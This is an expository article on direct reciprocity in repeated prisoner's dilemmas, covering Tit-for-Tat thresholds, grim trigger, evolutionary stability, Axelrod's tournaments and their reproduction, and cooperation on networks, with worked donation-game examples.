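# Tit-for-Tat and Direct Reciprocity in Networks: When Incentives Between Pairs Fail to Sustain Cooperation

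## Repeated games, reciprocity and networks

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner only according to how that partner has treated you. Its best-known form is Tit-for-Tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies what the partner did in the previous round. Biologists use the idea to explain why animals help one another even when helping puts them at a disadvantage, and engineers have built Tit-for-Tat into many networks whose members trade data. The standard theory concerns two parties who deal only with each other. In a network, each party has several partners at once, some of whom may want nothing it can offer. Tit-for-Tat can then fail to sustain cooperation, even among patient agents who all start out willing to follow it.

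### Why defection wins in a single round

David Hume described an early version of the problem in a passage about two farmers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit if they worked together on both fields. But the farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow expects no help once his neighbour's crop is harvested, so he doesn't help today. Both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the RAND Corporation in 1950, studied the version in which both sides choose at the same time. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name.

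In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. These payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player T instead of R if the other cooperates, and P instead of S if the other defects. Defection is better in both cases, so two players who each reason correctly end up with P, although both would have preferred R.

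The donation game is a simpler prisoner's dilemma that needs only two numbers. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the other player receives a larger benefit b. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. The values b = 3 and c = 1, which Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, take as the default for their simulations, produce these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

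| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

So T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Defecting gains a player exactly 1, whatever the partner does, because it saves the cost of cooperating. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain can depend on the partner's move. A player has a reason to cooperate if and only if defecting today lowers their future payoff by more than 1. Steady cooperation also earns each player more than taking turns exploiting each other, since alternating between 3 and −1 averages only 1 a round.

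The two players need not have the same payoffs. The dilemma remains even if one farmer's field is ten times the size of the other's, because each player's payoffs matter only relative to that player's own alternatives. But *both* must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If only one does, the two have no bargain to make with each other, because mutual cooperation would leave the other player worse off than mutual defection.

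### Repetition and the discount factor

Suppose the same two players meet again after each round. A player who defects today may now lose something tomorrow, and how much that loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away counts δ² times as much as one today, a payoff three rounds away δ³ times, and so on. Two players who cooperate forever in the donation game therefore each collect

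2 + 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

That stream is worth 20 at δ = 0.9, 4 at δ = 0.5, and only slightly more than the first round's 2 at δ = 0.1.

δ can also be read as the probability that the players will meet for another round, and the mathematics is the same. The pair can expect to play ten rounds if δ = 0.9, but only two if δ = 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people are said to be more courteous in villages than in big cities, and to tip better in restaurants near home, because they are more likely to meet the same people again.

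### Equilibrium, and threats worth carrying out

In a repeated game, a strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching strategies while the other player's strategy stays the same. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, because a player who cooperated would lower their own payoff and get nothing in return. Two players who follow Tit-for-Tat are also in equilibrium if δ is high enough.

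The folk theorem implies that, when players give enough weight to the future, almost any level of cooperation can be an equilibrium, from none to complete. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Nowak (2026) similarly argues in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* that whether natural selection leads a population to cooperate depends on details of the evolutionary process, such as the population's size and the rate at which new strategies appear. An equilibrium condition is best understood as a minimum requirement for cooperation. Self-interested agents will not keep cooperating for long if it fails, and they may not cooperate even when it holds.

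Nash equilibrium requires each player's plan to be optimal only in the situations that arise when both players stick to their plans. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a Nash equilibrium can rest on a punishment so harmful to the punisher that no sensible player would carry it out. In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test that allows only threats worth carrying out when the time comes. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if each is still a best reply to the other from any point in the game onward, including points that the players would reach only by mistake.

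Tit-for-Tat is not subgame perfect in general. If two players follow it and one defects once by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, while the first copies the other's last move and cooperates. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 1 per round in the donation game. If the wronged player had kept cooperating instead, both would have returned to 2 per round. A sufficiently patient player would therefore rather not retaliate, but the threat of retaliation is the partner's only reason to cooperate. A harsher rule, under which both players defect forever after any defection, is subgame perfect once δ is high enough to sustain cooperation, because a player who expects only defection from then on loses nothing by defecting too.

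### Why a known last round is trouble

If both players know that the game will end after, say, ten rounds, the threat of retaliation cannot sustain cooperation. Round ten is an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma, because no later round exists in which to punish anyone, so both defect. In round nine, both know that round ten will bring defection whatever they do now, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This argument, called backward induction, shows that defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect outcome.

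The backward-induction argument works even if the players don't know which round will be last, as long as both know of an upper limit on the number of rounds and know that the other knows of it. A shopkeeper has such a limit with every customer, because each sale takes time and nobody lives forever. Taken literally, the argument implies that no two people could ever cooperate out of self-interest, which is a good reason to examine its premises. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Both must also remain certain after a long run of cooperation that the theory rules out. If either has a small doubt, cooperating in the early rounds can make sense. In practice, people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

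Models usually avoid this difficulty by assuming, as an idealisation, that the probability δ of meeting again is constant, so the expected number of remaining rounds never changes. If that probability instead shrinks steadily and the players know the schedule, they can work out the round at which too little future remains to make cooperation worthwhile, and backward induction starts from there. Formulas with a fixed δ therefore suit partners with no particular end in view, but are a poor guide when both sides can see the relationship ending.

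### Direct and indirect reciprocity

The biological study of reciprocity goes back to Robert Trivers's *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), which modelled how natural selection could favour costly help to others, so long as selection also worked against cheats who took help and returned none. His examples were fish and other animals that clean parasites off their hosts, warning cries in birds, and human beings. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton recast the question as a prisoner's dilemma between pairs who may or may not meet again, and supported their analysis with a computer tournament among strategies.

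Direct reciprocity uses only one's own experience. Under indirect reciprocity an agent looks at how someone has treated *others*, which brings reputation into play. The two can give opposite advice. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, imagine that Bob has always been good to Alice, but that Alice has seen Bob defect against other people. Direct reciprocity tells Alice to cooperate with Bob, and indirect reciprocity tells Alice to defect. (The "generalized" kind in their title means passing on to the next person whatever treatment one has just received.)

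The difference in strength can be very large. Pal and colleagues model a population of n players who meet in random pairs while everybody else looks on. Each onlooker has a probability ε of mistaking cooperation for defection or the reverse. With direct reciprocity alone, full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance δ that a given pair will meet again exceeds c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. With indirect reciprocity the requirement becomes

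δ > c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

The factor n − 2 appears because a player who cheats one partner now faces consequences from all the other players as well. For 50 players and an error rate of 1 per cent, the threshold drops from 0.33 to about 0.01, so two players who will almost certainly never meet again can still have good reason to cooperate. At an error rate of 30 per cent, the threshold is still only about 0.08, but once the error rate rises a little above one third, the scheme stops working in a population of this size because reputations no longer reflect conduct accurately enough.

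These figures assume that everyone sees everything and that partners are interchangeable, in that anybody may meet anybody and help is worth 3 to whoever gets it. Neither assumption holds in most networks.

### Agents on a network

A network consists of agents and the links between them, and two agents who share a link are neighbours. Xu, Song and van der Schaar (2013), in *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents*, give a general model. In every period each agent i chooses, separately for each neighbour j, how much to share with it: an amount aᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing) and 1 (the maximum). The agent's payoff for the period is

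uᵢ = bᵢ(what i's neighbours give to i) − cᵢ(what i gives to its neighbours).

The cost cᵢ is the sum of the amounts that i gives away. The benefit bᵢ never falls when a neighbour gives more, and it is concave, meaning roughly that each further unit adds no more than the one before. The model covers, for instance, sensors that pool noisy measurements of the same quantity. Each agent sums its payoffs over time, discounted by δ, as in the two-player game. The donation game is the smallest case, with two agents, a benefit of 3 for each unit received, and a choice between giving 0 and giving 1.

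The network game, when played once, has the same outcome as the donation game. An agent's giving only lowers its own payoff, so each agent does best by sharing nothing, whatever the others do. Xu and colleagues prove that the single-period game has no other equilibrium.

Two features are new, though. First, either end of a link can send to the other, but one end may not want what it would receive. For example, an agent with a precise instrument may have a great deal to offer a neighbour with a crude one and almost nothing to learn in return. A link has mutual interest when each side values what the other can give; otherwise benefit flows in only one direction. Second, bᵢ depends on everything i receives from all its neighbours together, so the value to i of one neighbour's help can depend on what the others already provide, which cannot happen with only two players.

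Agents on a network also see less than the onlookers in Pal and colleagues' model. An agent knows what it gave, what each neighbour gave it, and how well it did, but not automatically how its neighbours have treated their other neighbours, some of whom it may have no link to. Tit-for-Tat needs only this private history, which is a large part of its appeal to engineers. Punishing on behalf of others requires more information, because an agent that suddenly receives nothing from a neighbour cannot tell from its own records whether that neighbour is cheating or carrying out a punishment triggered by someone else's offence. Xu and colleagues get round this by giving every agent a tamper-proof device that informs only the agent's neighbours whether it has shared as it was supposed to.

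Tit-for-Tat has no such device and no reputations, so it relies entirely on what a single partner can withhold. An agent i that stops giving to j saves the cost aᵢⱼ but risks losing j's contribution. The single-link threat is the difference between i's benefit with that contribution and its benefit without it. In the two-player donation game the threat is 3 and the saving is 1, so a reasonably patient player has reason to keep giving. On a network the threat can be smaller than the saving, and on a one-way link it can be zero, so the risk of losing one partner may not be enough to sustain cooperation.

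## How Tit-for-Tat makes cooperation pay between two partners

A Tit-for-Tat player copies its partner's last move, so the partner's choice in one round determines only whether the player gives or withholds in the next. The partner gains by cooperating if the benefit it receives in the next round outweighs what it gives up in this one.

### The threshold in the donation game

Suppose that Bob follows Tit-for-Tat, and that Alice knows this and is choosing how to play against him. If she cooperates in every round, so does Bob, and her total payoff is

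(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − δ).

If she defects in every round, she receives b in the first round, because Bob opens by cooperating, and nothing after that, so her total is b. Cooperating is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

Alice could also defect once and then follow Tit-for-Tat herself. In the second round she copies Bob's cooperation while he copies her defection, so she pays c and receives nothing. In the third round they swap roles, and they go on swapping forever. Her total is

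b − δc + δ²b − δ³c + … = (b − δc) / (1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), steady cooperation is at least as good when (b − c)(1 + δ) ≥ b − δc. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves δb ≥ c, which is again δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is 1/3, and Alice's totals look like this:

| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect once, then Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
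| 1/3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 20.00 | 3.00 | 11.05 |

It is no accident that all three plans tie at the same δ. Each time Alice gives, she pays c now and receives b one round later that she would not otherwise have received. That later benefit is worth δb to her today, whatever she does in other rounds. If xₜ is 1 when she cooperates in round t and 0 when she defects, counting rounds from zero, her total payoff against Bob is

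b + (δb − c)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …).

When δb is larger than c, every act of cooperation adds to her total, so she does best by always cooperating. When δb is smaller, every act reduces her total. The formula also covers all her other plans, such as defecting for several rounds and then cooperating. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes from Northwestern University, analyzes that plan separately and gets the same threshold.

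The requirement is often mild. A δ of 1/3 means the pair can expect to play only one and a half rounds. The requirement becomes demanding when b is only slightly larger than c. If b is 1.1 and c is 1, the threshold rises to 0.91, and the pair must expect to play eleven rounds.

These calculations treat δ as outside Alice's control, which is not always realistic, since she might cheat Bob and then move on to someone who has never met her. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, reviews a model by Enquist and Leimar in which defectors leave as soon as a partner stops cooperating. If finding a new partner takes a very long time, cooperation is stable when partnerships last more than T/R rounds on average, which is 1.5 rounds for b = 3 and c = 1, as before. But if a defector can find a new partner within half a round, no partnership lasts long enough to make cooperation stable.

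### Other payoffs, and why Axelrod's game needs more patience

In prisoner's dilemmas where the gain from defecting depends on the partner's move, the two ways of cheating have different thresholds. Steady cooperation beats permanent defection when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

It beats taking turns when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS) / (1 − δ²), or δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

Alice needs to check only these two alternatives. All that matters to her about the past is whether Bob is about to cooperate or to defect, so she has a best plan that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Starting from Bob's opening cooperation, such a plan can only lead her to cooperate forever, defect forever or alternate. The condition for Tit-for-Tat to be in equilibrium with itself is therefore

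δ ≥ max[(T − R) / (T − P), (T − R) / (R − S)].

In the donation game, T − R equals c, while T − P and R − S both equal b, so both fractions reduce to c/b. Axelrod's tournament used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which make the fractions 1/2 and 2/3. The threshold is the larger of the two, 2/3. At δ = 0.6, Alice would earn 7.5 by cooperating forever, 6.5 by defecting forever, and about 7.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation, so Tit-for-Tat would fail to keep her cooperating.

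### Why a patient player would rather not retaliate

The same arithmetic shows how patient a wronged player must be to prefer forgiving to retaliating. If Bob defects once by mistake and Alice retaliates, they start taking turns defecting, and her payoff from that point is (b − δc)/(1 − δ²). If she forgives him, she gets (b − c)/(1 − δ). She compared the same two sums when deciding whether to cheat. Forgiving is better whenever δ exceeds c/b, so a player patient enough to be deterred by the threat of retaliation would rather forgive than carry it out. At δ = 0.9, retaliating would leave Alice with 11.05 instead of 20.

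A player who gives to a Tit-for-Tat partner loses c and gains b one round later, whatever the partner has just done. If this exchange is worthwhile for the player, they should give every round, even right after being cheated.

*Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tests whether Tit-for-Tat is subgame perfect by checking every situation that can arise between two Tit-for-Tat players. A strategy is subgame perfect if and only if no player can ever gain by changing a single move and then returning to the strategy. After mutual cooperation, neither player gains by defecting if δ ≥ c/b. After one player has defected, the offender must be willing to cooperate while the other retaliates, which also requires δ ≥ c/b. But the wronged player must prefer retaliating to forgiving, which requires δ ≤ c/b. The same upper limit applies after mutual defection, when each player must prefer to keep defecting. Tit-for-Tat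 is therefore subgame perfect only if δ equals c/b exactly. In the notes' game, c/b is 1/2, because the payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus a constant. With Axelrod's payoffs, Tit-for-Tat is never subgame perfect, since sustaining cooperation requires δ ≥ 2/3, while continuing to defect after mutual defection is optimal only if δ ≤ 1/4.

How much this matters depends on who is playing. A computer program that runs Tit-for-Tat will retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off, and anyone who deals with it should expect that. A person, however, can reconsider at every step. Bob may reason that Alice will let a defection pass if she is patient, and he then has little reason not to try one.

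### Grim trigger

A harsher rule, grim trigger, defects forever after any defection. A player who cheats against it collects b once and nothing afterwards, so the threshold in the donation game is again c/b. A cheat cannot take turns defecting with grim trigger as it can with Tit-for-Tat, so in other games too only permanent defection matters, and the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) writes the same condition as r + δ − 1 ≥ 0, where r is the reward for mutual cooperation when payoffs are scaled so that P is 0 and T is 1. Axelrod's payoffs give r = 1/2, so grim trigger requires a δ of at least 1/2, while Tit-for-Tat requires at least 2/3.

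Grim trigger's threat is credible, unlike Tit-for-Tat's, but only if each player reacts to any defection, including their own. Suppose each player reacts only to the partner's defections, and Bob defects. Alice will defect from the next round on, but Bob's rule tells him to cooperate in that round because Alice has not yet defected. He would lose c and gain nothing, so he would rather break the rule. The problem disappears if both players switch to defection as soon as either defects.

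Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. A compromise is for both players to defect for k rounds after a defection and then resume cooperating. When b = 2 and c = 1, grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.5, while *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives thresholds of about 0.618 for two rounds of punishment and 0.544 for three. One round is not enough at any δ below 1, because the offender gains 1 immediately and loses only 1 a round later.

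Yet Tit-for-Tat needs only one round of punishment because, to restore cooperation, the offender must give during that round while receiving nothing. This leaves the offender b worse off in that round than under steady cooperation, whereas mutual defection would leave the offender only b − c worse off. The larger loss makes one round enough to deter defection, but only if the wronged player is willing to withhold.

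### Evolutionary stability

So far the players have been calculating their best moves. Biologists usually imagine a large population in which strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does strictly worse. Either the alternative earns less against the common strategy than the common strategy earns against itself, or these two payoffs are equal and the common strategy earns more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

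Axelrod and Hamilton had found that no defecting strategy could invade a population of Tit-for-Tat players when δ was high enough. This is weaker than evolutionary stability, because it does not rule out the spread of a more cooperative strategy. Unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as Tit-for-Tat players when paired with either type, as the review *Game theory in biology* points out, so they can become more common by chance. Defectors exploit them and, in a large population with random pairing, start to gain when unconditional cooperators make up more than 1 − c/(δb) of the population, which is 63 per cent at δ = 0.9. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) simulated a population of 20 players, which spent much of its time drifting between reciprocal and unconditional cooperation until it contained enough unconditional cooperators for defectors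 to invade.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no pure strategy (one that makes no random choices), including Tit-for-Tat, is evolutionarily stable once the future matters enough. According to the general bound that Brembs quotes, their proof covers every δ above c/b in the donation game, which is exactly the range in which Tit-for-Tat can support cooperation. They concluded that the result "casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions" about how reciprocity evolves.

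Their argument works even without chance. Suppose nearly everyone plays Tit-for-Tat, and a few newcomers play Tit-for-Two-Tats, retaliating only after two defections in a row. Players of these two strategies always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same. This changes when a few players of Suspicious Tit-for-Tat join, who defect in the first round and then copy their partner. A Tit-for-Tat player who meets one of them retaliates, and the two keep taking turns defecting, which earns the Tit-for-Tat player about 8.9 in total when b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. A Tit-for-Two-Tats player doesn't retaliate against the first defection, so both cooperate from then on, and the Tit-for-Two-Tats player earns 17. Tit-for-Two-Tats therefore earns more on average and spreads.

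A few players who always defect would reverse this result and favour Tit-for-Tat, because it cooperates with them only once before it stops, while Tit-for-Two-Tats cooperates twice. Whether a population keeps its reciprocators can therefore depend on which rare strategies are present.

Brembs notes that Lorberbaum extended the proof in 1994 to strategies that involve random choices. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the result of this instability as an endless cycle. In any equilibrium, including one in which everybody defects, a new strategy can enter by doing as well as the existing one, and its presence can then allow another to invade that could not have done so alone. Making the strategies more sophisticated does not prevent this. Populations therefore move between cooperation and defection, and how long they spend in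 each depends heavily on how new strategies arise.

If players never make mistakes, two cooperative strategies look identical whenever they meet, even if they would respond differently to a defection. Occasional mistakes expose those differences, so the strategies no longer do equally well. A follow-up paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-Tat does not meet this condition, because a patient player would rather forgive than retaliate. *Game theory in biology* names two strategies that are stable when players make mistakes, a "contrite" version of Tit-for-Tat and "win–stay, lose–shift", in which a player repeats a move that brought a good payoff and changes one that did not.

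### What the folk theorem adds

Repeated cooperation in general does not share Tit-for-Tat's weaknesses. The version of the folk theorem in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* covers every pair of average payoffs that two players could reach by mixing the four outcomes. If both averages are higher than the payoff from mutual defection, then for all δ close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces them. Steady cooperation meets this condition, so two sufficiently patient players can support it with credible threats, for example by using grim trigger.

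Many unequal arrangements also meet this condition. If Alice gives in every round and Bob only in every second round, then with b = 3 and c = 1, Alice averages about 0.5 a round and Bob about 2.5. Both do better than the 0 they would get if neither gave, so the arrangement can be an equilibrium between patient players. If Bob gave only one round in four, Alice would average −0.25, and no threat could hold her to the deal, because she can always secure at least 0 by refusing to give. The theorem sets a lower limit on what each partner must get, but it does not determine how they divide the gains above that limit.

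### From one pair to many

In the simplest network, every link is a donation game with the same b and c, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its earnings from all its links. Each agent follows Tit-for-Tat separately with each neighbour. If an agent stops giving to one neighbour, it saves c and loses b a round later, just as it would if it had no other neighbours, because the payoffs from its other links stay the same.

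With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, an agent with ten neighbours earns 10 × 20 = 200 by cooperating on every link. If it defects forever against one neighbour, it gets 3 from that link and 180 from the rest, or 183 in total. If it defects against all ten, it gets 30. Both the saving and the loss from defecting grow in proportion to the number of neighbours cheated, so that number cancels out of the comparison. The threshold for δ is therefore still c/b, however many neighbours the agent has.

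Collective punishment would not lower the threshold here either. If all ten neighbours cut the agent off for cheating any one of them, the agent would do best to cheat all ten in the same round, and both its gain and its loss would again be ten times those with a single partner. In the model of Pal and colleagues, by contrast, players meet one partner at a time, so a cheat cannot exploit everybody before others learn of the cheating.

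Links can differ. Suppose an agent gives up 1 to help each of two neighbours and gets back 3 from one and 1.2 from the other. Its thresholds are 0.33 and 0.83, so at δ = 0.5 it has reason to keep helping the more generous neighbour but not the other. The neighbours have their own thresholds, and cooperation on a link requires both agents to meet theirs. If cooperation fails on one link, it continues on the others as before.

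Evolutionary models often build in this independence. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, for example, compute each individual's payoff as the average over separate repeated games with every other member of the population. It makes the theory of a single pair apply to a group of any size, but only under four assumptions:

- Both sides value the link. Each agent needs a benefit b from its neighbour that is larger than its own cost c. An agent that wants nothing its neighbour can offer has no reason to give, however patient it is.
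- Benefits add up. One neighbour's help must be worth b regardless of how much the others provide. If benefits are concave, the loss of one neighbour matters less to an agent that already receives plenty.
- Agents see each other's actions correctly and carry out their own as intended. Murase and Baek distinguish "partner" strategies, which aim at mutual cooperation and leave a defecting co-player worse off, from "rival" strategies, which never let the co-player come out ahead. Tit-for-Tat is both, but only if nobody makes mistakes. Even an accidental defection sets off retaliation, which is why some versions, such as generous Tit-for-Tat, forgive a proportion of defections.
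- Retaliation reaches only the offender. An agent must be able to withhold help from one neighbour while continuing to help the rest. If it can only share with all of them or with none, punishing a cheat also deprives neighbours who did nothing wrong, and they may retaliate in turn.

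## Where Tit-for-Tat does well: tournaments, evolutionary models and experiments

Tit-for-Tat has done well where those four assumptions hold or nearly hold. The evidence comes from computer tournaments, models of evolving populations and laboratory games. Most of it supports reciprocity in general, and only the early tournaments favour Tit-for-Tat in particular.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1980 Axelrod reported two tournaments in which computer programs written by academics and hobbyists played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries.

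Entrants in the first tournament knew how long a match would last, which gave them a reason to defect near the end. For the second, which had 63 entries, Axelrod announced only that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. That makes δ about 0.997, far above the 2/3 that Tit-for-Tat needs with these payoffs. But he actually drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His paper lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 moves) but gives the average of all five as 151. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) infer from this in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that the fifth was 156. Rapoport entered Tit-for-Tat again, as a Fortran function that returns the opponent's previous move, and it won again.

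Axelrod attributed Tit-for-Tat's success to five traits. It is "nice", meaning that it never defects first. It retaliates when provoked and forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again. It doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple.

Tit-for-Tat cannot outscore an opponent in a match. It defects against a cooperating opponent only when that opponent has just stopped defecting, and each run of defections by the opponent begins with a round in which Tit-for-Tat cooperates and gets 0. So Tit-for-Tat finishes every match either level or 5 points behind. It won the tournaments because it earned close to 3 points a round in many of its matches, while more aggressive programs provoked each other into mutual defection.

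In later tournaments, too, strategies that won many matches did not necessarily win overall. In Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016), *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate strategies outscored many of their opponents but ranked poorly on total points. A few programs, though, beat many opponents and also scored well in total.

### Running the second tournament again

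No copy of the first tournament's code survives. The entries to the second survive, but not the final program that Axelrod used to run them. For their 2025 study, Knight and colleagues changed the original Fortran entries only as needed to make them run correctly today, then played the whole tournament 25,000 times with the same five match lengths. The runs differed only in the random choices that some programs make.

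Tit-for-Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, labelled k42r in the code, won about 31 per cent, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. Their average scores were close, at 2.878 and 2.861 points a round. Borufsen's program behaves much like Tit-for-Tat but also has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent looks random or hostile.

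Most other entries finished within three places of their original rank. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Its code did not reset a counter between matches. Knight and colleagues corrected this error, but nobody knows whether it affected the original result.

The field in the second tournament suited Tit-for-Tat. Entrants knew how well it had done in the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with programs like it. Overall, players cooperated in 75 per cent of moves, and the leading programs cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Against such opponents, a program that never defects first and quickly returns to cooperation misses very little of the gain from mutual cooperation.

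A few newcomers rarely changed the outcome. Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from a modern software library and added every possible set of one, two, three or four of them to the original field, which made nearly 79 million different tournaments. Tit-for-Tat came first in 85 per cent of the fields with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. Larger changes had more effect:

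| Field | Mean cooperation rate | Winner | Tit-for-Tat's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 63 entries | 0.75 | Tit-for-Tat | 1st |
| Original entries plus those of a 2012 tournament | 0.73 | A more forgiving strategy | 4th |
| Original entries, 1% of moves flipped by mistake | 0.65 | A less cooperative original entry | Below 10th |
| All 272 strategies | 0.63 | A machine-trained strategy | Below 16th |

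In the field of 272 strategies, eleven of the top sixteen were produced by machine training. They cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. Tit-for-Tat can't exploit them because it never defects first, so it never discovers which opponents would tolerate defection. It earns 3 points a round from an unconditional cooperator, while an exploiter earns 5. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th. Omega TFT, a modified Tit-for-Tat, came third, so the basic idea remained competitive even though the simplest version did not.

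When mistakes were added, the winner cooperated in 61 per cent of moves, slightly less than the field as a whole. Tit-for-Tat, which retaliates even against accidental defections, cooperated in 70 per cent. Knight and colleagues point out that the test is a little unfair to the entrants, many of whom would probably have written error correction into their strategies if the original rules had included mistakes.

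### Reciprocity in evolving populations

In an evolving population, unlike in a tournament with a fixed field, a strategy's success changes the opponents it faces next. In *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) study this process on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. Each individual plays a repeated donation game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Some individuals reciprocate, as Tit-for-Tat players do, and the rest always defect.

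How much the network helps depends on how strategies spread. Under "death–birth" updating, a randomly chosen individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with those with higher payoffs more likely to win it. Under "birth–death" updating, the whole population competes to reproduce, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c that reciprocators need when δ is 0.5. In a "well-mixed" population, anyone can meet anyone else.

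| Reciprocators… | Well-mixed | Death–birth, k = 3 | Death–birth, k = 10 | Birth–death, k = 3 | Birth–death, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resist a few defectors | 2 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.50 | 2.11 |
| can take over from a single individual more often than by pure chance | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.25 | 3.73 |
| do better than defectors however rare or common they are | never | 1.86 | 5.29 | 4 | 11 |

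The 2 in the first row is the usual threshold, since δ > c/b means b/c > 1/δ. The last row shows the largest effect of the network. In a well-mixed population, a lone reciprocator loses c by helping each defector it meets and gets nothing back, so selection always works against reciprocators when they are very rare. On a network, offspring live next to their parents, so a reciprocator that reproduces has another reciprocator for a neighbour, and the two help each other round after round.

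Death–birth updating makes all three conditions easier to meet than in a well-mixed population. Birth–death updating makes it harder for reciprocators to resist defectors but easier for a single reciprocator to take over. These differences matter most when partnerships are short. At δ = 0.9, where partnerships are longer, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed to resist defectors is 1.11 in a well-mixed population and between 1.08 and 1.17 on the networks with three or ten neighbours.

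If players make no mistakes and the links are independent, the number of neighbours has no effect on an agent's incentive to cooperate. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that the number can matter if players with more partners make more mistakes. In one version, a player with ten partners makes the wrong move a quarter of the time. Even if the game never ends, a single Tit-for-Tat player under death–birth updating then needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred to have a better-than-chance prospect of taking over.

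These results assume that payoffs have only a weak influence on who reproduces. They also cover only reciprocators and unconditional defectors, leaving out the unconditional cooperators whose gradual spread can undermine Tit-for-Tat. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) removed the second restriction by letting mutants use any rule that a machine with a finite number of internal states could follow. With reciprocity alone, the population swung endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was much more common. The cause was the two-step invasion that Boyd and Lorberbaum had described, in which a harmless newcomer makes it possible for a harmful one to invade.

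They then added some assortment, meaning that individuals met others with the same strategy more often than by chance. Even a small amount was enough for natural selection to favour high levels of cooperation, which the population maintained through conditional strategies.

Even a little assortment can help reciprocators get started because they gain from cooperating with each other over many rounds. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and nearly everybody defects. A rare Tit-for-Tat player meets another with probability r and earns 20. Otherwise it meets a defector and loses 1. Defectors earn about 0 from one another, so Tit-for-Tat does better if 20r > 1 − r, which means r must exceed about 4.8 per cent. If partners met for only one round, a pair of cooperators would earn 2 each instead of 20, and r would have to exceed one third.

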